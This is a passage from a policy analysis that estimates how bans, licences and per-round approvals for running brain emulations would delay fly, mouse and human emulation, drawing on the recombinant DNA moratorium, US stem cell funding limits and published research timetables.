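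A complete human connectome is much more likely than a mouse one to need backers who want to run it, because it would cost far more. The first BRAIN CONNECTS grants come to about $30 million a year. At that rate, it would take ten years to fund the first mouse connectome, which could plausibly cost $300 million. A human one would take more than 3,000 years at today's prices, which Schons estimates would bring the total to $100 billion, and 33 years even if the price fell to $1 billion. Medical funders could increase their budgets, but they could also answer many of their questions with maps of small regions or coarser maps of the whole brain.

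Sandberg and Bostrom expected large investors to arrive once researchers had demonstrated the key technologies and a plausible route to profit. They also thought extra money would help more with scanning and computing, where a company can simply buy more equipment, than with gaps in neuroscience. If a ban kept investors away, it could therefore slow human scanning considerably, even though scanning involves no running. A ban on animal emulations might have some of the same effect, because Zanichelli and colleagues expect validated emulations of small animals to help justify spending on mammal emulations.

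A ban on running human emulations could last longer in practice than it does in law if funders put off paying for scans. Suppose the ban ends in 2050 and scanning a human brain takes three years. If funders pay for the scan early enough to finish it by then, the first run can happen in 2050. If they wait for the ban to end, it can't happen until 2053. An end date fixed in advance would reduce the problem because funders could start three years early, but they couldn't plan this way if the ban lasted until somebody answered a question about consciousness.

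### Rules that catch harmless work

A law as broad as Metzinger's ban could also restrict scanning directly. Even a narrower rule could deter a university that wanted to avoid a dispute with a regulator, or make people reluctant to donate their brains. A clear statement that the rule doesn't apply to collecting, tracing or sharing brain data would remove most of the legal risk. It would do less to reduce stigma, which doesn't depend on the law's wording.

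Limits on two earlier fields, recombinant DNA and embryonic stem cells, give some idea of how far such effects spread.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, some scientists working on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, feared that their research might create dangerous microbes. On 26 July 1974, *Science* published an open letter from a group convened by the biochemist Paul Berg, asking researchers to stop until an international conference could assess the hazards. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, this was the first voluntary moratorium in science, and everyone observed it. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with rules on containment. The pause lasted seven months, but the NIH turned the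 rules into guidelines in 1976 and did not relax most of them until around 1980.

The ethicist LeRoy Walters judges that Asilomar and the NIH committee probably set the research back by no more than two or three years. He gives this estimate in the foreword to a memoir of the controversy by Donald Fredrickson, who directed the NIH for much of this period. It is an opinion, not a measurement, and Walters sat on the committee for three terms. He suspects that the lack of a clear procedure for revising the guidelines mattered more than their initial strictness, because without one any proposed change could look like a breach.

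The recombinant DNA case offers some support for the worry about lost knowledge. Fredrickson writes that the rules "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks", because researchers needed experiments to find out how dangerous the experiments were. Limits on running emulations could create a similar problem, and it might be harder to solve. Regulators eventually concluded from laboratory experience that recombinant DNA posed no unique danger, but no comparable experience would settle whether an emulated mouse can feel pain.

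The dispute over recombinant DNA also shows how easily a debate about risky experiments can spread to a whole field. According to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015), on the day the NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, was debating a total ban on recombinant DNA research, including at Harvard and MIT. The council never adopted it. A legislature alarmed by the idea of minds in computers might similarly propose to ban brain mapping along with brain emulation.

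But recombinant DNA is a poor guide to how long scanning would be delayed. Joining DNA was the field's basic tool, so limits on it delayed almost everything that depended on it. Running an emulation comes near the end of the work, and researchers can map brains without it. The two or three years are better seen as a warning about guidelines that have no revision procedure.

### The limits on embryonic stem cells

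Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body. Scientists first isolated them in 1998 using a method that destroys embryos. On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding to research on cell lines that already existed. Companies, charities and states could still pay for work on new lines, but a laboratory that also received federal money for approved lines had to keep the two kinds of work physically separate. The policy lasted until March 2009.

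Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, tried to measure the policy's effect on American research. They took the field's most important papers from before the policy and counted the later papers that cited them, by country. For comparison, they did the same with early papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes that became prominent at about the same time and faced no such limits. After the policy, American output was 35 to 40 per cent below the expected level. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and output then recovered. Three years of such a shortfall would add up to slightly more than one year's expected output.

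The recovery came mainly from elite universities and from scientists with partners abroad. Furman and colleagues think the elite universities found other sources of money, while collaboration gave Americans access to countries with looser rules. Researchers without rich donors or foreign partners had fewer ways to work around the policy.

A more reassuring study, *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015), counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells up to 2010 and found no significant overall effect on American output. Scientists in the United States contributed to 34 per cent of these papers, compared with 29 per cent of papers on other stem cells in the same years and 34 per cent of those on RNA interference.

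The two studies' results differ less than their headlines suggest, since both show an early lag followed by recovery. Vakili and colleagues counted only 42 papers on these cells in the first five years after the discovery, so even a large early drop would hardly affect their total. Losing a year's work could still be painful at the time for researchers in a small field.

Replacement money from American states helped. Vakili and colleagues report that states provided $250 million for the research in 2007, although Furman and colleagues note that only a limited part of the money states had approved had become research grants by then. Output grew fast in the states that funded the work early and fell in those that never did. Emulation researchers could also move, and more easily, because a connectome is a file they can send abroad. But only a very rich backer could replace the money for a human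 scan.

The same data cover ten countries with tight restrictions, where embryonic stem cell research was typically illegal. Scientists in those countries contributed to 11 per cent of the papers on embryonic stem cells but 28 per cent of those on other stem cells. Public attitudes might explain part of the gap, since a country that disapproves of such research may have fewer scientists who want to do it. Still, tight restrictions seem to have discouraged the research they targeted far more than the American funding limit did, while the stem cell research that the laws allowed remained strong. That is encouraging for brain mapping, which would still be allowed if running emulations were restricted.

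Some evidence suggests that limits on one kind of research can also harm work they permit. In 2007 scientists reported how to turn ordinary human cells into iPS cells, which behave much like embryonic stem cells but don't require embryos. Stanford Medicine (2011) reports that 98 of the 158 papers on iPS cells in 2010 also used embryonic cells, often to compare the two, so limits on embryonic cells could hinder iPS research too. Brain mapping could come to depend on running emulations in a similar way. Methods for inferring a neuron's behaviour from a scan have to be checked, and for behaviour that involves the whole brain, the best check may be to run the model.

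Uncertainty about the rules can also hold back research. After a legal challenge to the Obama administration's more permissive policy led to a temporary ban on federal funding, researchers surveyed American stem cell scientists. Of the 370 who took part, 50 were delaying plans for embryonic stem cell research, 34 (9 per cent) were moving away from it and 44 said the uncertainty was impeding further research, according to California Healthline's *Survey*. The paper, *Policy uncertainty and the conduct of stem cell research* (2011), also found effects on scientists who didn't work with embryonic cells. If the same percentage moved away from brain emulation, a field of 500 people would lose about 45.

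The dispute over stem cell research is a closer parallel to emulation than the one over recombinant DNA, because it concerned the moral status of what researchers were using rather than safety. The rules also covered only part of a larger field. The main difference is that stem cell research was already fashionable, and states and wealthy donors were eager to pay for it. Emulation has far fewer supporters, so it might recover more slowly from a loss of public money.

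### Where the effects would be strongest

The risk to scanning changes with the animal.

| Animal | Lost knowledge | Lost money |
|---|---|---|
| Fly | Little effect on fly maps, which already exist, but fewer lessons for later scans | Small |
| Mouse | Potentially serious if the rule also stops fly and fish runs | Moderate at most, since medical and scientific funders want the map |
| Human | Serious if nobody has run a mammal first | Potentially very large |

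For a mouse, lost knowledge is the stronger concern. Existing funders have good reasons to keep funding the mapping, but the resulting map might lack what an emulation needs. This risk would be much smaller if the rule exempted fly and fish emulations or allowed them under a programme licence.

The loss of funding for the human stage is probably the strongest of these effects. No current programme has nearly enough money to map a complete human connectome, and a ban on running the resulting emulation would remove one of the main reasons to try. A programme licence should do much less harm because running an emulation would still be possible, though investors might wait for the licence before paying for microscopes.

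A law written too broadly could do more damage than either, since it could stop brain mapping in any species. It is also the easiest problem to avoid, because lawmakers need only exempt brain data. None of these rules is likely to delay progress in computers.

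## How long the delay would be

The delays below are original calculations, since no published estimate exists. They combine two published timetables with several assumptions, some of which are guesses. On the slow timetable, people do most of the work and a human emulation is decades away. On the fast one, AI does everything except the physical steps, and the work takes about a year. On both timetables, a hold-up at one stage delays the emulation only by the time that exceeds the stage's slack, which is how late the stage can finish without delaying the emulation.

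### The slow timetable

Schons expects a well-validated emulation of an insect-sized brain between 2029 and 2034 if the field gets about $100 million. If that works, he thinks a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these dates optimistic. A mouse emulation could take ten years longer, and a human one 20 to 50 years longer, which would move it to between the late 2060s and the late 2090s.

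Other forecasts for the mouse differ widely. MIT's McGovern Institute reports that the fly connectome took six years and that researchers expect a mouse connectome to take another 10 to 15. Eon Systems, the start-up behind the virtual fly, plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Gizmodo's *Could this AI simulated brain lead to human mind uploading* calls that timeline ambitious, "to put it mildly". Eon's target is a poor basis for planning because no mouse connectome exists.

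Schons gives ranges, but calculating a delay requires a single date for each step. The dates below fit his optimistic ranges, and each refers to the start of that year.

| Step | Assumed date |
|---|---|
| Fly emulation passes its tests, after three years of fitting and repair | 2032 |
| Mouse connectome is complete and fitting begins | 2034 |
| Mouse emulation passes its tests | 2037 |
| Human scan begins | 2041 |
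| Human scan ends and testing begins | 2046 |
| Human emulation passes its tests | 2048 |

The fly work could run two years late without delaying the mouse work. The mouse work could run four years late without delaying the human scan, assuming the scan has to wait for cheaper microscopes and more money. Any delay to human testing would delay the overall schedule.

### The fast timetable

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the 2026 memo posted on the forum LessWrong, gives the fast timetable. With superintelligent AI doing the software work, three physical steps remain: 3 to 12 months to learn how neurons respond and change, 2 to 4 months to test a mouse emulation, and 2 to 4 months to scan a human brain. The first step is slow because laboratories have to grow neurons from stem cells, and each batch must mature for one to three months before experiments can start.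 The shortest version of this step uses two batches, one to find the rules of neuron behavior and one to check them. The mouse step includes at least one scan and probably some repeats.

The three steps add up to between 7 and 20 months. The memo's own total is about six months if everything works the first time, and easily more than twelve if not.

This estimate is informal. The author used the AI model Claude extensively for the calculations and the writing, and labels the appendices as Claude's work. Nobody has scanned a mouse brain with 20 electron microscopes, although the author writes that this "took roughly four years". The figure is a projection, similar to Wellcome's plan. The existing map of just one cubic millimetre took nine years, according to Princeton University's *Scientists map the half-billion connections that allow mice to see* (2025).

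The human scan is also a projection. At the speed of the expansion microscopy method the memo starts from, one microscope would need about 900,000 years to image a human brain. Optics 56 times faster exist, but they don't yet show enough detail to trace every neuron. If they did, the total would fall to 16,000 microscope-years. Finishing in two to four months would then take 48,000 to 96,000 microscopes, and the world makes a few hundred comparable ones a year.

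The timetable also ends with the scan, before anyone has tested the human emulation. According to the memo, emulations would run at up to about five times natural speed, so checking whether one keeps its memories for a simulated year would take at least ten weeks.

Schons doubts that AI could speed up the whole project this much. He expects extraordinary acceleration in places, but says that chemistry and physics limit how fast tissue work can go, and that much of the skill comes from years of practice. The memo also has three steps, while Schons has dozens. Thirty-six steps of two weeks each would take almost 17 months, even if none failed. New discoveries could lengthen the work further, for example if researchers find that they need to stain for hundreds of molecules instead of a few.

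The date when the fast timetable might start depends on progress in AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews forecasts of AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Prediction markets and models based on computing power put this in the 2030s. The median answer in a large 2023 survey of experts was 2047, but it deserves less weight because the survey is older. Some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI laboratories, expect such AI within one to four years. The fast timetable could therefore overtake the slow one before researchers finish a mouse emulation.

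### What AI has sped up so far

AI already does some of the work on images and models. *Autoproof* (2025) describes software that examined a million loose fragments in the map of the male fly and attached 200,000 of them without human checking. This replaced about four person-years of proofreading, while people spent 44 person-years on the same map.

General-purpose AI models have been less useful for proofreading. *ConnectomeBench* (Brown, Kirjner and colleagues, 2025) found that the best ones were promising but worse than experts. Those models are now old, but *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics* (2026) found that most newer open models did no better than chance without extra training, although closed models beat chance at checking neurons. Specialised software such as PATHFINDER remains the stronger evidence that proofreading will soon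 need few people.

Building programs on a finished brain map has become very quick. A 2026 headline from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞*, contrasts the ten years Google spent mapping a fly's brain with the two days a master's student using GPT-6 needed to get a virtual fly flying in a video game.

A study from December 2026 reached this speed with a live animal. Exin, a San Francisco start-up, connected Claude Opus 5 to a mouse in a virtual-reality chamber for three nights, according to IT之家's *Claude Opus 5接入活体小鼠脑电信号，三晚构建出数字孪生体* (2026). Claude chose what the mouse saw and heard, and received its brain waves, muscle signals and movements. It predicted the mouse's response before each experiment and corrected its model afterwards. On the third night, it ran 2,185 trials.

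The team then tested the model on 390 trials it had kept back. Predictions of when the mouse would be startled correlated at 0.95 with what happened, and predictions of its brain waves at 0.73, according to 新智元's *Claude开始克隆大脑了！三夜造出“数字鼠”，黑客帝国既视感* (2026). The model underestimated how strongly the mouse moved and performed poorly on unfamiliar stimuli and single trials.

Exin's model is a simulation of one mouse rather than an emulation, because it contains no map of the brain's wiring. Brain waves combine the activity of huge numbers of neurons, and the memo expresses strong scepticism about using such coarse measurements to work out how synapses change, since many different rules could produce the same readings. But the experiment shows that an AI can run the cycle of predicting, testing and correcting on a live animal. In October, an AI agent at the same company chose a gene therapy and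 a site in a mouse's brain, then injected the therapy there with a robotic arm. Machines are therefore starting to do some of the skilled physical work that Schons expects to be slow.

None of this has yet cut the time needed to collect brain data to months, and The Transmitter still reported a five-year plan at Stanford in November 2026. The evidence fits a faster version of the slow timetable better than the memo's 7 to 20 months.

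### One approval or fifty

On either timetable, the delay depends heavily on how often researchers have to ask for permission. Suppose a team needs 50 rounds of testing and repair to get from a fitted model to a validated emulation, and a regulator takes eight weeks over each decision, as European law allows for an animal project. If the team can do nothing else while it waits, the total wait is

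$W = n \times a$

where $n$ is the number of approvals and $a$ is the length of each. Fifty approvals of eight weeks take 400 weeks, or nearly eight years.

| Review design | Approvals | Total wait |
|---|---|---|
| Every repair round, eight weeks each | 50 | 400 weeks |
| Every repair round, one week each | 50 | 50 weeks |
| Every tenth round, eight weeks each | 5 | 40 weeks |
| One programme licence, with separate approval for the three harshest tests | 4 | 32 weeks |
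| One programme licence | 1 | 8 weeks |
| One programme licence, requested during scanning | 1 | None |

The actual wait for repeated approvals could be shorter. Researchers sometimes have to record more data after a failed test, as Zanichelli and colleagues explain, and a regulator could review the next run while they do. If 20 of the 50 rounds needed at least eight weeks of new recordings, the wait would fall to 240 weeks, or 4.6 years. But this works only if the team can describe the next run before it has the new data.

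A programme licence avoids most of this delay because the team can apply while the microscopes are still running. If licences last five years, as they can for European animal research, a longer project will need renewals, but the team can also apply for those early.

Eight weeks is less than 1 per cent of a 20-year project and about 30 per cent of a six-month one. Repeated approval also causes a greater proportional delay when research is faster. At five minutes per decision, approving each of the 2,185 trials Claude ran in one night would have taken more than a week. Exin instead set limits in advance, such as a ban on rapid flashing that might cause a seizure, and Claude chose its experiments within them. A welfare rule for emulations could work the same way.

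### Delays on the slow timetable

The table applies each rule to one animal at a time and assumes 50 repair rounds and eight weeks per approval. For rules that set conditions on how researchers do a run, it assumes, as a guess, that fitting, testing and repair take 10 per cent longer.

| Rule | Animal | Slack before the next animal's work has to wait | Delay to this animal's emulation | Delay to the human emulation |
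|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on runs | Fly | 2 years | 4 months | None |
| Conditions on runs | Mouse | 4 years | 4 months | None |
| Conditions on runs | Human | None | 2 months | 2 months |
| Programme licence | Fly | 2 years | Up to 8 weeks | None |
| Programme licence | Mouse | 4 years | None if requested before the connectome is finished | None |
| Programme licence | Human | None | None if requested during the scan, otherwise up to 8 weeks | The same |
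| Approval of each round | Fly | 2 years | 7.7 years | 1.7 years |
| Approval of each round | Mouse | 4 years | 7.7 years | 3.7 years |
| Approval of each round | Human | None | 7.7 years | 7.7 years |

The fly is the only animal for which even a programme licence might cause a delay, because people already run fly models and would have to stop while they applied. A regulator could avoid this by letting existing work continue until it decided.

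Requiring approval of each round for all three animals would delay the human emulation by 17 years. Applying the rule to each animal alone would cause delays that add up to only 13 years, because the fly and mouse work share four years of slack before the human scan. Once delays to the fly work have used up that slack, every extra week on the mouse delays the human emulation by a week. If the rule applied only from the mouse onward, the delay would be about 11 years.

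Eight weeks may be too short for the first applications. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), ethical constraints on animal and human welfare become more complex with mammals. If the regulator took two years to decide, the mouse work would not be delayed as long as the regulator started now. Starting in 2034 would delay the mouse emulation by two years, but the schedule has enough slack that the human scan would not be delayed.

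### Delays on the fast timetable

The first physical step, learning how neurons work, takes 3 to 12 months and doesn't require anyone to run a whole brain. A team that applied for a mouse licence on the first day could have a decision in eight weeks, before it had a mouse model to run. It could apply for the human licence when the human scan began. The shortest possible scan takes two months, or just under nine weeks, so an eight-week decision would arrive shortly before it ended. If the regulator took 11 weeks, using the extension that European law allows, testing could start about two weeks late.

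The table uses the memo's assumption of very few repair rounds as well as the earlier figure of 50.

| Rule | Animal | Slack | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions that make the tests 10 per cent longer | Mouse | None | 6 to 12 days |
| Programme licence, eight weeks | Mouse | 3 to 12 months | None |
| Programme licence, eight weeks | Human | 2 to 4 months | None |
| Programme licence, six months with preparation | Mouse | 3 to 12 months | Up to 3 months |
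| Approval of each round, two rounds | Mouse or human | None | 16 weeks each |
| Approval of each round, 50 rounds | Mouse or human | None | 7.7 years each |

Fifty approvals would take far longer than everything else on this timetable combined. Superintelligent AI might repair a model in minutes, so a team could easily want hundreds of rounds. AI could also help a regulator read applications faster, but as long as people made the final decisions, the research would probably speed up more than the review.

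A programme licence causes no delay in the table only because the table assumes a regulator is ready to receive the application. If nobody starts setting up the scheme until the AI arrives, and setting it up takes two years, the mouse tests would start 12 to 21 months late, which could more than double the length of the project. Governments can wait several years before designing a licence on the slow timetable, but on the fast one they have to design one before anyone needs it.

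The terms of a licence could delay research more than the licensing decision itself. The memo suggests that a cautious team might want to validate an emulation of another species, such as a monkey, before attempting a human. If a regulator required this and the monkey emulation took as long as the mouse emulation, the requirement would add two to four months. It would probably add more, because a monkey's brain is much bigger.

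Slow manufacturing could keep some of these delays from postponing the human emulation. Making 48,000 suitable microscopes in a year would require more than 100 times the world's current output. If supplying them took two years, the human scan couldn't start before month 24. The neuron experiments and mouse tests take between 5 and 16 months, so they could finish 8 to 19 months late without delaying the scan. A few repeated approvals for the mouse would then no longer delay the human emulation.

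### Bans

How long a ban delays emulation depends mainly on when governments lift it. The table shows how a ban from 2027 to 2050, the end date Metzinger proposes, would affect the slow timetable.

| What the ban covers | Human emulation arrives | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Running human emulations | 2052 | 4 years |
| Running mouse and human emulations | 2060 | 12 years |
| Running any animal or human emulation | 2063 | 15 years |
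| All work towards emulation, including scanning | 2071 | 23 years |

A ban on human emulations alone causes only a short delay, because researchers can finish the human scan and validate a mouse emulation before the ban ends. If the ban covers every animal, they start testing fly emulations in 2050, finish the mouse emulation in 2056, and only then begin the five-year human scan. They could save those five years by scanning a human brain during the ban, but they would risk destroying it before they knew what to record.

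If the human emulation would otherwise arrive in 2068 because scanning stays expensive for 20 years longer, even a ban on running any animal's emulation until 2050 would not delay it, because the mouse work would still finish in 2056, five years before the human scan could start. If difficult neuroscience caused the extra 20 years instead, the ban could delay the human emulation by many years, because researchers would need much of that time to run and repair models.

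On the fast timetable, the same ban causes a longer delay the sooner superintelligent AI arrives. Suppose it arrives in 2035 and the three physical steps would then take a year without a ban. If running emulations is banned until 2050, the team could study neurons and build microscopes before then, but would still need four to eight months after the ban ends for the mouse tests and the human scan. The scan would finish more than 14 years late.

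A ban that ended when superintelligent AI arrived would delay human emulation much less. The memo estimates that all the field's work before then would save only half a month of later work if the AI is three years away, and three months if it is 20 years away, because the AI could quickly redo most of what people had worked out. On those figures, stopping all emulation research until the AI arrived would delay human emulation by three months at most.

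That estimate is probably too low for the longer wait. If Schons's optimistic dates are right, researchers would have a validated mouse emulation well before 2046. The memo allows 5 to 16 months for the neuron experiments and mouse tests, and a team that had already done this work might save most of that time. The ban would also delay fly and mouse emulations by years if researchers could otherwise have finished them before the AI arrived.

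Some proposed bans, such as Bradley and Saad's moratorium, have no end date. To estimate the effect of such a ban, suppose the chance that it ends is the same every month, an assumption the memo makes about a moratorium on AI. If the ban lasts $L$ years on average and the stage it stops has $s$ years of slack, then

$\text{average delay} = L \, e^{-s/L}$

The term $e^{-s/L}$ is the chance that the ban outlasts the slack. If it does, the ban lasts another $L$ years on average, because on this assumption a ban is no closer to ending after ten years than at the start.

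With four years of slack, an open-ended ban that lasts ten years on average causes an average delay of 6.7 years, compared with six for a ban of exactly ten years. With ten years of slack, the open-ended ban causes an average delay of 3.7 years, and the fixed ban causes none. The open-ended ban delays research more because it can last much longer than the slack. The formula leaves out any time funders lose by waiting to see whether the ban will end.

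### The assumptions that change the answer most

On the slow timetable, a rule that protects emulations from the mouse onwards and requires an eight-week approval for each of 50 repair rounds per species delays the human emulation by 11.3 years. Each row of the next table changes one assumption in this case.

| Change | Delay to the human emulation |
|---|---|
| One early licence for each species | None |
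| 5 repair rounds per species | 9 months |
| 200 repair rounds per species | 57 years |
| Each decision takes one week | 1 year |
| Each decision takes six months | 46 years |
| Protection begins with the fly | 17 years |
| Protection begins with the human | 7.7 years |
| The human scan starts as soon as the mouse work ends | 15.3 years |
| The human scan starts 20 years later | 7.7 years |

The delay depends most on what counts as one approval, which a regulator can choose. The wait is the number of rounds multiplied by the length of each decision, so a proportional change in either has the same effect. Slack matters less in this case because the human tests have none. It matters more for rules that cover research only up to the mouse stage, but the evidence for slack there is weak. Neuroscience was often the last part to arrive in Sandberg's forecast, so the mouse work may have none.

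The number of repair rounds is the assumption with the least evidence. The memo's figure for a mouse is one or two, but each of those rounds includes a new scan, and a team would probably make many smaller repairs in between. Researchers could replace the guess with a count by recording every repair to their current fly models. On the slow timetable, a regulator would have that count two years before anyone had a complete mouse connectome to run.
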